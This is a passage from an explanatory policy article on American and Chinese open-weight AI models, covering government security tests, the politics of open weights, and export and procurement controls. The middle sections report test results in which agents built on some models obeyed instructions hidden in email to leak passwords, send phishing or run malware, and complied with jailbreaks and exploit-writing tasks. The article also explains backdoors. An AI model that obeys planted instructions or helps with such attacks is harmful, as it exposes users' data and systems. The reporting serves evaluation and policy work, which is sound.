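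The US government is supporting open models through the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. In May 2026 the department chose Reflection as a model provider for the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, a small American AI laboratory that has built a 400-billion-parameter open model.

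The Department of Energy is asking universities, companies and laboratories for material to train AI models on. This includes scientific text and code for general training, and worked examples, practice tasks and grading rules for the later stages. The first applicants had one week to apply and another two to deliver (Department of Energy, 2026). Contributors must settle the rights to their material before the department will accept it.

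Genesis could give American models scientific data that Chinese developers don't have. Once the weights are public, however, Chinese researchers can use the models as freely as American ones. The programme also seems to provide much less than Lambert wanted. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) states that the company secured the computing power itself and will do the training, so the government appears to be contributing mainly expertise and data rather than a large new cluster of chips.

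### The industry's letter, and Anthropic's objection

In July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, 25 companies published an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let small companies build on advanced AI cheaply and keep control of their data. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and called for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying of closed models.

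Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories of the open-weights letter. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

The letter never mentions China, though several signatories depend on Chinese models. DoorDash uses Kimi, and Fireworks AI rents out Kimi models and helped Harvey train one. A ban would deprive these companies of a cheap supplier, so they had a commercial reason to defend open weights in general, whatever they thought about American leadership.

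Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that capable open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. The letter's signatories accept that fact but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders find more faults in a model they can examine. They cite open-source software as the precedent.

That precedent fits only partly. When someone finds a fault in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users can protect themselves by installing it. If someone finds that a model can help people attack power stations, its maker can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for models that can do serious damage. It is weaker as a reason to restrict American releases alone, since attackers would still have the Chinese ones. Anthropic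 also sells closed models and would gain from less competition from open ones.

### What government tests found

The US government's own tests give some idea of what restricting Chinese models would protect against. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the findings concern the weights.

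One test measured agent hijacking, such as when an agent sorting a user's email obeys a message telling it to send out the user's passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

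To test for political bias, CAISI counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek did poorly, but the results covered only that company, so they don't show that Chinese models in general are insecure. Later tests suggest that the security of Chinese models varies a good deal.

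In July 2026, for example, CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document), it first ran separate trials to choose the most effective attack. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2 in the main test. Software that invented new attacks eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against closed American ones. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

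Political bias depends heavily on the language. When CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so these percentages can't be compared with DeepSeek's. A Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore might notice the bias, but an American company that uses Kimi to write code in English probably never would.

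CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability and safeguards, not political bias. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

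The two institutes published this a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. Results of earlier tests took much longer to appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

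CAISI also estimates how far Chinese models lag behind. It treats models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 78% of the time.

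CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI included tasks that had never been public and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. In 2025, CAISI had found one American model 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

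### Risks in the weights and risks in a Chinese service

Some of the worries about DeepSeek apply to its app and paid service but not to a company that runs the weights on its own server. For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

| Risk | Weights on an American server | Service run by the Chinese maker |
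|---|---|---|
| The maker sees the user's prompts | No | Yes |
| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes, unless the service filters them |
| Answers follow the party's line | Yes, unless further training removes this | Yes, and the service can add its own filters |
| The maker changes or withdraws the model | No | Yes |
| A user removes the safeguards | Yes | Much harder |

The last row applies equally to gpt-oss and Muse, so a criminal with the files of any open-weight model does not need a jailbreak. The jailbreak results matter more to a company such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its public website.

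Buyers also worry about backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a maker trains into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. Running a model on an American server would not remove a backdoor, and the CAISI findings described here do not establish whether any Chinese model has one.

### American restrictions

The United States first tried to control exports of American model weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required licences to send many countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

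The exemption made practical sense, because a licence can control who receives a file only while the file is secret. It also had little immediate effect. By the usual rule of thumb, even Inkling, released 18 months later, took only about 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework.

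Restrictions on Chinese models began with government devices. In January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned its app from state-owned phones and computers. Those measures applied to DeepSeek's service, but Congress has since considered excluding Chinese weights from anything the federal government buys.

Zhou describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to exclude models from ten Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would also exclude derivatives, including fine-tuned, quantised, merged and distilled models, if a substantial part of their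 weights or training comes from those companies' models.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Harvey's Tenet would clearly fall under the Senate's definition, because both companies trained Kimi's weights further. Inkling is a harder case, because officials would have to decide whether Kimi K2.5's part in its fine-tuning was substantial. Distillation is also hard to detect from outside, so the Defense Department would depend mostly on its suppliers to disclose such contributions.

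The government could also punish the laboratories. After the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, companies feared that the Commerce Department would put Chinese model makers on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Zhou found that the department had not listed any of them over distillation by October 2026. A listing would hurt a laboratory that needs American technology, but Americans could still use its models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Harvey still trained Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

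Treasury sanctions would have more effect, because they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. Large hosts of Kimi K3 would probably have to stop, because they need an agreement with Moonshot. Hosts of DeepSeek-R1 would be less exposed, because they do not need an agreement with DeepSeek. Moonshot's stricter licence terms have therefore made its newest model easier for the US government to block.

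The main new restriction in force concerns chips. American law already barred sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to close this gap. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must identify who is using their machines. Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will pass them on.

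The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models. The rule does not restrict models they have already trained. Data centres must look into who ultimately owns their customers, which may be difficult if a Chinese laboratory rents through an intermediary. The licences may also slow down countries, such as Singapore, that want to train their own models.

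In early December 2026, American companies could evidently still download Chinese weights and sell products built on them. Neither of the proposed government bans had become law when Zhou described them in mid-October. The administration was divided. Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models. But a company that hopes to sell to the Defense Department already has reason to avoid a Chinese base model, because replacing it later would require retraining and retesting the product.

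### Beijing's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the ministry publishes the final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

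The exemption protects everyone who already uses Qwen or Kimi, but it may not fully cover future models. A model that Alibaba has not yet published is not public technology, so if it fell within the listed categories, Alibaba would presumably need at least a simplified licence to release it. Officials could then approve small models quickly and delay a flagship without announcing a ban on open releases.

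Chinese companies have also withheld models without being told to. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, when it was trying to earn more from Qwen. Commercial pressure and government caution both encourage companies to keep models closed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any one decision.

### What governments can still control

The American government was able to take Claude Fable offline for two weeks in June 2026 because Anthropic held the only weights and every user went through its servers. Nobody could do that with Kimi K3 after 27 July. The American government could order Hugging Face to delete the files, and the Chinese government could order Moonshot and ModelScope to do the same, but hosts and private users in many countries would still have copies. Either government could ban use of the model on its own territory, but the ban would mainly affect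 companies that obey it and would have no force abroad.

Washington has the most control over large models, because few companies can run them without a hosting provider. If it banned American providers from offering Kimi K3, most of the providers' customers would lose access within days, although the model's files would still exist. The same ban would hardly affect people who run a small Qwen model on their own laptops. Excluding Chinese models from government purchasing affects fewer users but is much easier to defend and enforce. Chip controls take longer to have an effect, because they act on models that laboratories have yet to train.

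Beijing has less influence over hosts abroad but can act earlier, by stopping a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model. The United States can't do this to a Chinese company, and can only make losing or banning Chinese models less disruptive by ensuring that good American ones exist.

Chinese laboratories will probably continue to release weights, though less uniformly than in 2025. Releasing small models brings them users and developers and takes few sales from their paid services. Chip shortages could even encourage releases, since a laboratory without enough machines to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let American hosts run them. Moonshot has found a way to charge those hosts. Laboratories can also publish weights to reach foreign companies that refuse to send data to China and will not buy a Chinese model in any other form.

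Whether the best models will have open weights is less certain. Alibaba has alternated between releasing and withholding the weights of its flagships, so its future choices are hard to predict. Moonshot and DeepSeek depend more on open releases for their reputation abroad. If either also launched a flagship without weights, and kept it closed for several months after the ministry published its final list, that would be much better evidence of a lasting change than Alibaba's decision alone.
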